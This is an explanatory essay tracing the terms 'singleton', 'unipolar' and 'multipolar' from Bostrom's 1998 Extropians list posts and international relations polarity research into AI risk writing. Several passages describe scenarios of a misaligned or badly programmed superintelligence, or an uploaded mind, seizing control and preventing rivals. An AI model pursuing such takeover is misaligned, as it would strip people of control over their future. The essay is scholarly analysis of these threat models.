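# The origins of "singleton", "unipolar" and "multipolar" in AI risk writing

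## The three words and the ideas behind them

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence often sort possible futures by how many powerful agents they contain. An agent is anything that makes decisions and acts on them, such as a person, a government, a company or a machine. These writers call a future with one dominant agent a "singleton" or a "unipolar" outcome, and a future in which power stays divided a "multipolar" one. The words have two separate origins, though they look like points on a single scale. "Singleton" grew out of a discussion in the 1990s among a small circle of futurists about what the world might look like once something more intelligent than humans existed. "Unipolar" and "multipolar" come from the study of international relations, where scholars use them to describe how many great powers there are. It isn't obvious whether terms for counting states also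 fit machines, and the answer depends on what each word meant before AI writers put the three together.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it the political sense. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) included a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine among the possible kinds. He also allowed that a singleton might contain any number of people and groups pursuing their own goals.

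In international relations, a system is unipolar when it has one great power among other independent states. The other states are weaker, but they keep their own governments and armies, and no authority stands above them. In AI risk writing, "unipolar" usually means that one agent is in control. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, use it for a future that a single superintelligence shapes. That is much closer to a singleton than to a world with one superpower, because other countries can and do defy a superpower.

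In international relations, "multipolar" means that there are three or more great powers; a world with two is "bipolar". AI risk writers mostly drop that distinction and use "multipolar" for any future with no single agent in control, even one with only two rival machines. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short AI Alignment Forum entry by Raemon and Dakara, uses the word for scenarios in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein require several superintelligences that shape the future between them. A world in which people keep thousands of AI systems as tools, and no superintelligence ever appears, is multipolar by the forum's definition but falls outside Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's scheme altogether. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, used "multipolar" differently in 2026, to describe an AI industry that one or two actors would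 find hard to dominate.

### Superintelligence and takeoff

Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom, and left open how it is implemented. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also records a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The choice of definition affects how many centers of power to count. A machine smarter than any individual person might still lose to a few billion people working through their institutions, but perhaps only another machine could check one smarter than all of them together.

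In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that machine intelligence might increase quickly. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one than people can, the better one could design one better still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted this passage, including the condition, in *Technological Singularity*.

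Good's reasoning shows how improvement could feed on itself, but not how quickly. If the easy improvements come first and each later one takes more effort, the loop may run no faster than ordinary technical progress, but it speeds up if each gain in ability more than offsets the extra effort. AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes as arguably an early stage of the loop. Good's reasoning also leaves open how many machines take part. An explosion could happen inside one system or across an economy of systems that sell and copy each other's improvements. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave a section of a paper to this contrast between "local" and "distributed" explosions.

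Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Its speed affects how many projects reach superintelligence at around the same time, because some developers start ahead of others. If the leading project is six months ahead of the next and takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes long before its rival begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two go through nearly all of it together, and others have time to join them. Bostrom linked speed to number in his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), which contrasted a transition that is "abrupt and singular" with one that is more "gradual and multi-polar".

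The link is looser than it looks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model with two machines, each of which needs the same time for takeoff, and in it the length of takeoff cancels out. The outcome turns on the leader's head start, and on how long the leader needs to prepare an attack and the follower a defence. (Their takeoff also ends sooner than the usual one: it is over once a machine acts on its own and can attack or defend, which may happen before it is superintelligent.)

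A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers, or people in general, would want it to have. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but with a superintelligence, people could lose control over their own future. ASIS International's account of the *2026 international safety report* describes loss of control as a hypothesised risk in which "at least one" AI system operates beyond anyone's control, which allows for more than one. But according to *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), most work on alignment, the effort to give AI the right goals, is about a single superintelligent system.

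Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to show why the number of superintelligences might matter. They suppose that one AI in ten is aligned. If a single superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a one in ten chance that it will be aligned. If many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to join coalitions with some of the rest, as small states do. They tentatively conclude that many superintelligences are safer than one, though they grant that people could die as bystanders in a long war among the machines. Their arithmetic works only if the machines' goals are roughly independent of one another. If every developer used the same flawed training method, the machines might all be misaligned, and having more of them would not protect people.

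Some of the futures in this literature start from a copied mind instead of a designed one. Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a particular human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it as software. The copy is called an emulation, or em, and in older texts an "upload". An em would start with the skills, memories and loyalties of the person it came from, and anyone with enough hardware could duplicate it or run it faster. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind at high speed "weak superhumanity". He thought the strong kind would require more than speed, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might still never reach a human insight. Copying also makes agents hard to count. A thousand copies of one lawyer are perhaps one agent if they keep the same goals and act together, but a thousand agents if they diverge.

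### Coordination problems

Bostrom was interested in singletons mainly because they could solve coordination problems. In a coordination problem, agents acting separately reach a result that they all like less than one they could reach together. The standard example is an arms race between two parties. A and B each choose whether to arm or hold back, and each scores the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A's score comes first in each cell.

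| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each party would most like to be armed against an unarmed rival, and would least like the reverse. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by arming. A therefore does better by arming, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both arm and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without malice or miscalculation when each party chooses sensibly for itself.

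If an agency above A and B is strong enough to punish whoever arms by taking away 2 points, restraint becomes the better choice for A whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 3 points for restraint and 2 for arming. If B arms, A gets 1 for restraint and 0 for arming. Bostrom wrote that the ability to solve global coordination problems is the one essential property that all singletons share, and he listed arms races first among the problems that "may be unsolvable" while many independent agencies remain at the top.

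He was right to write "may", because parties who expect to deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes restrain each other by threatening to retaliate, even with nobody above them. The scores are also assumptions. If A and B each liked mutual restraint best, scoring it 4 and a lone advantage 3, neither would have any reason to arm against a rival it trusted, and reassurance could secure restraint in place of punishment.

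Much of the disagreement about a race to build advanced AI is about these scores. Vinge thought every advance in automation gave such a compelling competitive advantage that forbidding one merely ensures that someone else gets it first, which matches the table above. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, however, says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, the second set of scores may be more accurate. Misalignment also changes the table, because the 4 for a party that arms alone assumes that the party controls what it has built.

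### The Extropians list

Three people did much of the early thinking about how many agents the future would hold. Bostrom was at the London School of Economics in 1998 and later worked at Oxford. Robin Hanson is an American economist who applies standard economics to futures full of brain emulations ("ems"). Yudkowsky is largely self-taught. He used to argue that self-improving AI could bring a fast intelligence explosion, as Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes, and he now regards advanced AI as a major threat to human existence.

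In 1998 all three wrote on the Extropians mailing list. The post *A double feature on the extropians* describes its members as techno-optimist libertarians and transhumanists, who hope technology will take humans past their biological limits. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the original archive contains about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years.

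The most relevant exchange on the list came out of Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson had invited 34 people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Good, to comment on what Vinge called the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes existing models of the future useless. Thirteen people sent comments, Vinge replied, and anyone could continue the argument on the list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

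### Four ways to date a term

"Singleton" can be dated by its first use, first definition, first publication or general adoption, and these dates are years apart. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, defined the term in a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky on 8 September, but he wrote of the definition as one he had already offered, so the first use must be earlier. In late November, Bostrom (1998), in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, was still looking for a really good definition.

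Publication came later, with some informal remarks in 2002, a book chapter called *The Future of Human Evolution* around 2005, and the note *What is a Singleton?*, which is dated 2005 and appeared in a journal in 2006. General adoption is the hardest of the four to date, though Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word to far more readers. Splice Today's *A Future World Order* (2024) says Bostrom invented the concept in 2005, but that is the date on the note, and he had defined the word about seven years earlier.

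The idea of a singleton may also be older than the word. In May 1998, Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, sorted possible futures along several axes in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*. One axis was the rate of change and another was the "post-human population size", for which he chose "single entity". His message does not use the word "singleton".

The date of "multipolar" also depends on which sense is meant. Scholars of great powers used the word decades before AI writers did. Bostrom's 2005 note mentions "a multipolar world" in passing, in a sentence about a nation or group that tries to create a singleton by force against powerful opponents. That use is still close to the diplomatic sense. His 2009 piece for Edge applied the word to the arrival of superintelligence itself, and his 2014 book devoted a chapter to multipolar scenarios.

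## Polarity in the study of international relations

Scholars of international relations took up polarity in earnest during the Cold War. There had usually been five or more great powers between 1815 and 1945, but now there were two, the United States and the Soviet Union, and both had nuclear weapons. *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), by the political scientist Morton Kaplan, popularized the comparison of systems with different numbers of powers. The practical worry was whether a world with two great powers was more or less likely to go to war than one with several.

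### What polarity counted

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the fullest account of why the number of great powers should matter in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He thought that states with very different governments and beliefs behaved in similar ways because of the structure of the system they lived in. That structure has three parts. The first is the ordering principle, which is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. The second is the functions of the units, which are alike because every state makes laws, raises taxes and defends itself, well or badly, whereas courts, armies and tax offices inside a country do different jobs. The third is the distribution of capabilities, or how much power each state has compared with the others. Anarchy has lasted for centuries and the functions stay alike, so only the distribution changes, and the number of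 great powers is a simple way to describe it.

The method came from economics. An economist who knows that a market has one seller, or two, or fifty can predict something about its prices without meeting anybody who runs the firms. Waltz treated each state as a single actor, like a firm, and assumed that it wants at least to survive. He knew that governments contain quarrelling ministries and that a few states have chosen to merge with others. But under anarchy nobody has to rescue a state that neglects its own safety, so he expected the states that last to behave much as if the assumptions were true. For protection they depend, as Waltz (2000) later put it, on their own internal efforts and on alliances. (Whether an AI system has a single will, or any wish to survive, is a separate question.)

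Waltz counted only great powers because he thought they set the conditions in which all other states act. He judged which states qualified by their population and territory, natural resources, economic strength, military strength, and political stability and competence, and he expected a great power to do well on all of these. He gave no formula for combining them and thought common sense was usually enough. That was reasonable in 1979, when the two superpowers were far ahead of everyone else, but it is little help in classifying a country that is strong in some areas and weak in others.

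### The dispute of 1964

Fifteen years before Waltz's book, the political scientists Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that war should become less frequent and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards many. They called a system stable if it was likely to keep its essential characteristics, with no single nation becoming dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. By this definition, which combines peace and durability, a system is no longer stable once one state dominates it, even if that happened without any fighting.

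Their argument starts from the number of pairs of powers in a system. Each of N powers can deal with N − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Two powers make one pair, three make three, and five make ten. When there is only one pair, every quarrel is between the same two states, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. With ten pairs, a state's opponent in one dispute may be its ally in the next, which gives the state a reason to limit its quarrels.

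There are also more outsiders who can help end a quarrel. Wayman's 1984 article *Bipolarity and War*, which tried to reconcile the two sides of the debate, gives the example of the 1968 talks between the United States and North Vietnam, when France offered Paris as a neutral meeting place. Wayman added that shifting alignments can also do harm, because a state that feels threatened in one dispute may stir up another to split the coalition against it.

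The second part of the argument is about attention. Governments can follow only so much at once, so a state with more rivals has less attention for each. If it divides its attention equally, each rival gets a share of 1/(N − 1).

| Great powers | Pairs | Share of attention for each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |

Deutsch and Singer supposed that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it behaves in ways that lead to armed conflict. If the minimum were 30 percent, a quarrel could escalate in a system of two or three powers, but not five. They were thinking of the arms races modeled by the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, in which each side increases its weapons in response to the other's. A state watching four rivals should respond less strongly to any one of them.

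Much of the argument depends on that minimum. Suppose that two powers, each watching only the other, have a 10 percent chance of going to war in a given decade. With five powers, each would divide its attention among four others, and if risk fell in proportion to attention, each pair would have a 2.5 percent chance of war. But there would be ten pairs, and if they were independent, the chance that at least one would fight would be about 22 percent, so war would be more likely than with two powers. The argument therefore needs risk to fall faster than attention, which could happen if quarrels that received less than a minimum of attention did not escalate. States may also divide their attention unequally, since a frightened state will probably watch the neighbor it fears most, however many others there are.

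Deutsch and Singer concluded that even a multipolar system destroys itself in the long run under balance-of-power rules. In a note, they cited the historian Arnold Toynbee's discussion of the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to ten between 1300 and 1527. They still judged a tight bipolar system much less stable, over both the short and the long run. They thought a shift towards more powers in the 1960s might give the world time to find a more dependable basis for order, if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In another note, they conceded that their argument didn't account for radical changes in weapons.

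Waltz argued the opposite a few months later in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, and developed the argument in his 1979 book. He agreed that more powers divide a state's attention but thought this made war more likely, because governments that have to follow many rivals miscalculate. When there are only two powers, each knows where the danger comes from, but when there are five, each must also guess which of the others will fight, on whose side, and how well. He made the same point in 2000, writing that uncertainties about relative strength multiply as the number of states grows, and that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate.

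His next reason was that two superpowers don't depend much on their allies. Each can balance the other by building up its own forces, which is more reliable than finding allies, and neither has to follow an ally into a war. He contrasted this with 1914, when Germany felt surrounded and had only one major ally in Europe, Austria-Hungary, so it could not risk losing it. Germany promised unconditional support, Austria-Hungary made demands that it did not expect Serbia to meet, and most of Europe was soon at war. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States could force Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt because it did not need them for its own survival. An ally's change of sides also mattered less. When China, the world's most populous country, became communist in 1949 and changed camps, the balance between the two superpowers held.

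Waltz also thought constant pressure was useful. Two superpowers with worldwide interests cannot ignore distant regions, so they respond early and often, and have frequent crises. He regarded the crises as a sign that the two were dealing with problems before they grew into a general war. The drawback is overreaction, as when a superpower fights in a country that hardly affects its security. He preferred overreaction to miscalculation, because overreaction wastes money and leads to limited wars, while miscalculation among several great powers had led to the First World War.

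The weakness of the case is that the Cold War was the only modern example of two superpowers, and both had nuclear weapons. Each could have destroyed the other even after being struck first, which could explain their caution regardless of how many such powers there were. Deutsch and Singer also wrote during the Cold War and had no multipolar system with nuclear weapons to compare it with.

Wayman showed that the two sides were partly talking about different things. Waltz used "bipolar" to mean that two states held most of the power. Many of Deutsch and Singer's reasons concerned alliances and the danger of a world split into two hostile camps. Either condition can exist without the other. During the Second World War, Europe had two camps but several great powers, while by the early 1970s it had two superpowers and looser camps than before. A world with two dominant states and many friendly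 ties across the divide could satisfy both Waltz and his opponents. They still disagreed about divided attention, which only evidence could settle.

### Testing the claims against the record of wars

Singer was already gathering data when the 1964 article came out. In 1972 he published a test with Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey that covered the major powers from 1820 to 1965. According to *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (Lee Ray and Bentley, 2010), they tested the hypothesis that the distribution of military and industrial capabilities among these states affects how much war they fight. The data came from the Correlates of War project, which records the wars, alliances and material strength of states since 1816. For points about five years apart, Singer and his colleagues averaged each major power's share of the group's total population, urban population, energy use, iron and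 steel production, military spending and military personnel. They then compared the distribution with the amount of war in the years that followed. They measured war in nation-months, so a war that two major powers fight for a year counts as 24.

To turn the shares into one number they used a concentration index:

CON = √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here s is each state's share, n is the number of major powers, and Σs² is the sum of the squared shares. Squaring gives extra weight to large shares. If all the states have equal shares, Σs² is 1/n and the index is 0. If one state has everything, the index is 1.

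If three powers have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the squares of the shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Subtracting 1/3 leaves about 0.047, dividing by 2/3 gives 0.07, and the square root is about 0.26. If the shares are 80, 10 and 10 percent, the squares add up to 0.66, and the same steps give 0.327, 0.49 and 0.70.

In the nineteenth century, more concentrated power tended to come before more war, which fits the view that rough equality among several powers keeps the peace. In the twentieth century, it tended to come before less war, which fits Waltz's view better. Concentration was measured every five years, which gives only about fifteen readings for each century, and the two world wars account for most of the fighting in the twentieth-century data. The reversal could mean that the effect of concentration changed, or that something else drove the wars in both periods.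 In 2010, Lee Ray and Bentley were still asking whether concentration and conflict were connected at all.

The index also doesn't measure polarity. Five powers with shares of 45, 45, 4, 3 and 3 percent are clearly bipolar, and their index is 0.51. If the shares are instead 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percent, one state is far stronger than each of the others, but the index is 0.50. Waltz would have expected these two worlds to behave very differently, but a study that used only the index would treat them as almost the same.

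Wayman measured polarity more directly, by adding up the shares of the two strongest states. He called power bipolar when those two held more than half of the major powers' capabilities, and multipolar otherwise. By this measure, power was multipolar 34 percent of the time between 1815 and 1965, and 27 percent of the major powers' wars began in those years, slightly fewer than expected by chance. But three-quarters of the wars under multipolar power were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those under bipolar power were small. The pattern weakened but didn't disappear when he moved the cutoffs.

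Wayman measured alliances separately. States that all had defense pacts with one another formed a bloc, and he counted each bloc, and each major power outside a bloc, as one pole. Over the whole period this measure had almost no correlation with the share of the two strongest states (0.01), which supports his claim that scholars had been using one word for two things. In the twentieth century, a shift towards more poles went with a fall in war (a correlation of −0.56), as Deutsch and Singer would have expected. In the nineteenth century, it went with a rise in war. Wayman suggested that rising hostility in that period may have led states both to leave their blocs and to go to war, but he had no data on hostility to test this, and he described all his results as preliminary.

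The choice of which states to count can also reverse a result. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, another political scientist, applied the formula for pairs to clusters of allies among all the world's states, and found that the twentieth century had more war when there were more pairs. Wayman objected that this gave small states too much influence. In 1960, Finland and Mongolia formed a cluster by Bueno de Mesquita's method. Adding it to the ten other clusters raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, so it affected the measure as much as NATO did. Wayman's own figures leave out every minor power, which is easier to defend in a study of great-power war. Overall, the evidence gives some support to Waltz's fear that wars among several great powers grow large, but much less to any simple rule about how often wars begin.

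### One great power

For a long time, hardly anyone in this debate considered a world with one great power. In his 1979 book, Waltz put the minimum at two great powers in a system where states must look after themselves. Wayman defined "unipolar" in 1984, but he meant a system in which no states are hostile enough to fear each other, whether or not one is stronger than the rest.

The end of the Cold War changed this quickly. In a 1990 *Foreign Affairs* article, the columnist Charles Krauthammer announced a "unipolar moment". *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) explains that he meant a period in which one superpower stood clearly above the rest of the international community. The word "moment" suggested that it wouldn't last. Waltz also expected other great powers to emerge and restore a balance, because states under anarchy have reason to fear any power that nobody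 can check.

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, disagreed and argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. He thought it would last because the United States led in every important kind of power at once, and no other state was likely to catch up for decades. Geography also helped, because the likely challengers were neighbors in Europe and Asia, and a state there that armed itself against the United States would alarm the countries around it first.

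He expected peace because no state could hope to win a long rivalry with the United States, so none would start one. Weaker states would do better to side with the strongest power than to resist it, and the United States had the means and the motive to calm disputes among them. He thought the main threat was that the United States might withdraw from the affairs of other regions.

This argument revived an old confusion about the word "stability". Waltz had used it in 1964 to mean both durability and peaceful adjustment. By 1979 he meant durability alone, and in 1993 he called the earlier usage a mistake. Wohlforth again required both. In his 2011 article *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro traced these changes and decided to avoid the word. He treated durability and peace as separate questions, and argued that a unipolar world can last and still have a lot of war.

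Monteiro accepted that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one, but he was concerned about other wars. When there are two or more great powers, a weak state in a dispute with one of them can often turn to another for protection, and the dispute becomes part of a larger rivalry. In a unipolar world, the weak state has no other great power to turn to. Some weak states give in, but others have more to lose by giving in than by resisting. They may try to acquire better weapons because they can't be sure what the great power intends, and it may attack to stop them. This can happen even if the great power only wants to preserve the status quo.

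It may also go further and use its freedom of action to change governments or borders in its favor. Or it may withdraw from a region, so the states there can fight each other without expecting it to step in. Monteiro thought Wohlforth had assumed that the United States would always stay involved and defend the existing order. He argued that a new unipolar power will probably try to dominate at first, because it inherits alliances from the previous period, but that the cost of its wars may later push it to withdraw.

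He supported this with figures from the Correlates of War project. The United States fought four interstate wars between 1990 and 2011, over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and was at war in 13 of those 22 years, or 59 percent. Great powers spent 18 percent of their time at war in the multipolar period and 16 percent in the bipolar one. He also compared how many wars began per great-power year, a unit that counts a calendar year with six great powers as six. The last column below gives the rate for the same wars per calendar year.

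| Period | Wars involving a great power | Wars per 100 great-power years | Wars per 100 calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar, 1816–1945 | 33 | 4.2 | 25.4 |
| Bipolar, 1946–1989 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Unipolar, 1990–2011 | 4 | 18.2 | 18.2 |

The unipolar period was easily the worst by Monteiro's measure, which is better for judging how likely a particular great power is to fight. Counting calendar years is better for judging how often the world sees a great power at war, and on that count the multipolar period was worse because it had many more great powers to start wars. Neither measure accounts for the size of a war, so Kosovo counts as much as the Second World War. The unipolar figures also come from one country over 22 years, which makes it hard to separate the effects of unipolarity from the choices of American presidents. Monteiro said the period was too short for a proper test,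 and offered his cases as illustrations of how such wars come about.

Terhalle (2011) replied in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?* that unipolarity is more peaceful than theorists predict, and that Monteiro had neglected domestic politics when he discussed which states a dominant power tries to remake. Monteiro kept to his main conclusion in a later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, where he argued that American preponderance could last in a world with nuclear weapons but would probably produce frequent conflict.

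### Hegemony, empire and world government

Monteiro distinguished unipolarity, in which there is only one great power, from hegemony by how much the strongest state controls. In a unipolar system, other states can defy the strongest one, and some can even deter it. He counted China, Russia, North Korea and the other nuclear-armed countries among those that can deter it, since each had a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if it were defending itself. If the strongest state could control how all the others behave abroad, he would call it a hegemon, and the system would have changed from anarchy to hierarchy, in which some authority stands above the other actors.

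Empire goes further because the subject peoples have no legally equal states of their own. Rome did not treat Gaul as a legal equal. The United States was stronger than France or Japan in 2011, but they were still its legal equals. Many scholars use "hegemony" more loosely than Monteiro did, for leadership that others mostly accept, so readers can't tell from the word alone how much control a writer means.

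World government would also end anarchy, by setting up an authority that the states or their peoples accept. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, defined a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence, and argued that one will eventually form. The essential change is that members could no longer make war on their own authority. A world state wouldn't need to abolish countries or govern everything from one capital. Wendt thought the European Union was already fairly close to the idea within its own region.

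Wendt argued that people and groups want recognition, meaning that others accept them as having standing and rights of their own. Those who don't get it will fight for it, and under anarchy nothing prevents the fight from becoming a war. As weapons grow more destructive, refusing recognition becomes more dangerous, so states gradually find it better to grant it and put their force under common control. He described five stages. States begin with no rules between them, then accept each other's right to exist, then stop settling disputes by war, then promise to defend each other against attack, and finally form a world state.

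He also gave reasons to expect that the process wouldn't stop at some other point. A world of separate nation-states leaves war possible, so the pressure remains. A peaceful federation of republics has no common force to deal with a member that turns aggressive. A world empire could suppress war for a while, but it would deny recognition to the peoples under it, and they would keep trying to break away. Wendt therefore held that the process can end only in an order that its members accept, whereas Bostrom's singleton might rest on force alone.

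Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable drew the most criticism. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon and Wendt (2005) debated whether it leaves room for human choice. Vaughn Shannon objected that if states and people can choose, history can go backward as well as forward, and a world state is possible but not inevitable. Wendt had allowed for delays, reversals, and many routes to the same end. But an argument that allows for setbacks of any length is very hard to test, because the absence of a world state at any given date can never count against it. His description of the pressures toward a world state is more useful than his prediction, since it gives reasons why a purely coercive world order might not last.

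### Is the world multipolar now?

China's rise has reopened the question of how many great powers there are. Brooks and Wohlforth returned to it in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Myth of Multipolarity*. They argued that the United States is still the only superpower, although its lead has shrunk enough that they called the system partially unipolar. In their view, China had a very large economy but lacked the technology and the worldwide military reach to be in the same class.

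A reply in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) used a lower standard. It argued that to influence major international decisions, a country needs a sufficient quantity of "good enough" technology, not the best. China had almost no computer industry of its own in the late 1980s and has since become a major producer of computer chips. The American lead in technology might not decide a war between the two countries. Brooks and Wohlforth asked whether China had matched the United States, while the reply was about whether China could stand up to it, which a country can do long before it becomes an equal.

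In her 2024 article *Back to Bipolarity*, Jennifer Lind compared China with past states that scholars have usually accepted as great powers. Several of those were much weaker than the leading state of their day, so China easily qualifies as a great power by the same standard. She concluded that the international system is bipolar. The Munich Security Conference titled its 2025 report *Multipolarization*, but found elements of unipolarity, bipolarity and multipolarity in the world at the same time.

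A multipolar world in the strict sense has at least three great powers, so anyone who calls today's world multipolar has to name one besides China and the United States. Russia has a nuclear arsenal to match the American one but a far smaller economy. India has the largest population of any country but much less wealth and military reach than China. The European Union has a large enough economy, but its members keep separate armies and often disagree about foreign policy. It has a fair claim to be the third pole only if it counts as one actor, since none of its 27 member states comes close alone.

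## Bostrom's singleton, 1998 to 2005

Bostrom reworked his definition of "singleton" several times between 1998 and 2005. He wanted a word for a world in which the power at the top has no rivals, without implying that everyone in that world shares a mind or obeys a dictator. He had to say how much a group's members must decide together before they count as one actor, which is also the difficulty in deciding whether the European Union is one pole or 27 smaller states. The resulting definition covers far more than an AI that takes over the world.

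### Two routes to a single power

On the Extropians list in May 1998, Clemmensen predicted a "single entity". He expected the first superintelligence to be one person working closely with a computer. The pair could quickly improve its computer half, so he saw no reason to think that a second superintelligence would appear before the first had taken over the world. Another member, Paul Hughes, asked if the result would be one ego with uploaded humans as cells in its brain. Clemmensen replied that this was his opinion but only one of many possibilities, and he admitted that his assumption of near-instant change was easy to attack. His prediction depended on that assumption, because others could catch up if the first superintelligence needed years to improve.

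Bostrom had already described a different route, through shared values. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997, revised September 1998), he asked why nobody has seen signs of alien civilizations. Even if most civilizations stayed home, it would be strange if no faction in any of billions of them ever sent out a self-copying probe. One possible answer was that superintelligent machines everywhere find the same good reason not to colonize space indiscriminately, and either take power or persuade their governments. He called the idea that all advanced cultures end up alike the strong convergence hypothesis.

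His weaker "track hypothesis" held that a civilization like ours has only a few possible long-run courses, each hard to leave once it has begun. Better technology lets people reshape the world to fit their desires, and eventually reshape those desires to fit their higher-order desires, or desires about what to want. If the most influential agents have only a few higher-order desires, the world can settle into only a few end states. Bostrom illustrated this with a story he called somewhat ludicrous, in which one of two religions arises in every civilization and uses drugs and implanted electrodes to keep its members and win converts. The religion comes to dominate its planet, then rebuilds as much of the universe as it can to suit its values. He didn't use the word "singleton" in the paper, but either religion would qualify as one without needing a ruler.

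### Definitions on the mailing list

In a reply to Yudkowsky on 8 September 1998, Bostrom defined a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition", and added that only physical nature and its own standards limit what it does. Yudkowsky had referred to Bostrom's "noncompetitive ecology", which Bostrom said could mislead because a singleton might choose to have fierce competition inside it. The "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the non-distant future. Bostrom also linked to a paper on the subject, which he described as bulky but very unfinished.

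This definition mostly describes what a singleton lacks. Taken literally, it would fit a tribe on an undiscovered island, which has no outside competitors but controls almost nothing. Bostrom had also not yet included internal threats in the definition, so it is unclear whether a government with no foreign rivals would count if it could still fall to a coup.

The question of what goes on inside a singleton came up again in November, in a thread about singletons and programming. In his message *SI*, Yudkowsky (1998) asked if the world really needs five billion copies of the algorithm for walking, one in each human brain, and claimed that ideal efficiency requires only one entity after the singularity, among all the races of all the universes. Anders Sandberg, another member, had objected that a single copy of anything is fragile and had asked what the efficiency was for, a question to which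 Yudkowsky had no answer.

Two days later, Bostrom wrote that a singleton doesn't imply "a unity of mind" and could contain many independent minds, including human ones. He thought the concept had more to do with global efficiency. His example of a future without a singleton was Hanson's model of a wasteful race to colonize space. He wrote that the singleton hypothesis doesn't specify what the efficiency is for, and that one possible purpose was to let humans and posthumans (their much more capable successors) pursue their own goals without coercion.

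In one sense, we can call behavior efficient or wasteful without knowing its goal. If every settler uses up resources to outrun the others, nearly all of them get less of whatever they want than they could have had under an agreement. This is the coordination problem from the arms race table, and the ability to solve such problems is what all singletons had in common in Bostrom's 2005 note. By this standard, a world is a singleton if it avoids results that everyone likes less than another they could have reached, regardless of how many minds it contains.

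Peter McCluskey, also on the list, thought that Bostrom had described a "noncoercive world government", and that the phrase sounds odd because it is hard to have both at once. Bostrom answered on 29 November with an example about uploads. A singleton could arrange their world so that they were physically unable to injure each other, steal, or forcibly stop others from forming their own communities. Nobody would need to use threats or punishment to prevent these acts. McCluskey still had a point, because someone has to design such a world and keep control of the computers that run it, and the uploads would depend completely on whoever has that control.

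### A danger and a remedy

The word "singleton" next appeared in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which defined an existential risk as one that could destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom sorted these risks into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and "crunches" leave humanity alive but unable to develop further. In a "shriek", a posthuman world comes about but achieves only a narrow range of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization slowly loses the things people value.

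All three of the shrieks he described are takeovers by a single power. In one, an uploaded person starts an intelligence explosion by upgrading its own hardware and mental design. If this happens suddenly, the upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stays near the human level, and it might then prevent anyone else from uploading. In another, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues its faulty goals. The third is a repressive world government, which a small group might set up if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. Bostrom thought the shrieks together had a substantial probability. He also listed a misguided world government among the crunches, in which a religious or ecological movement might use advanced surveillance or mind control to stop progress permanently.

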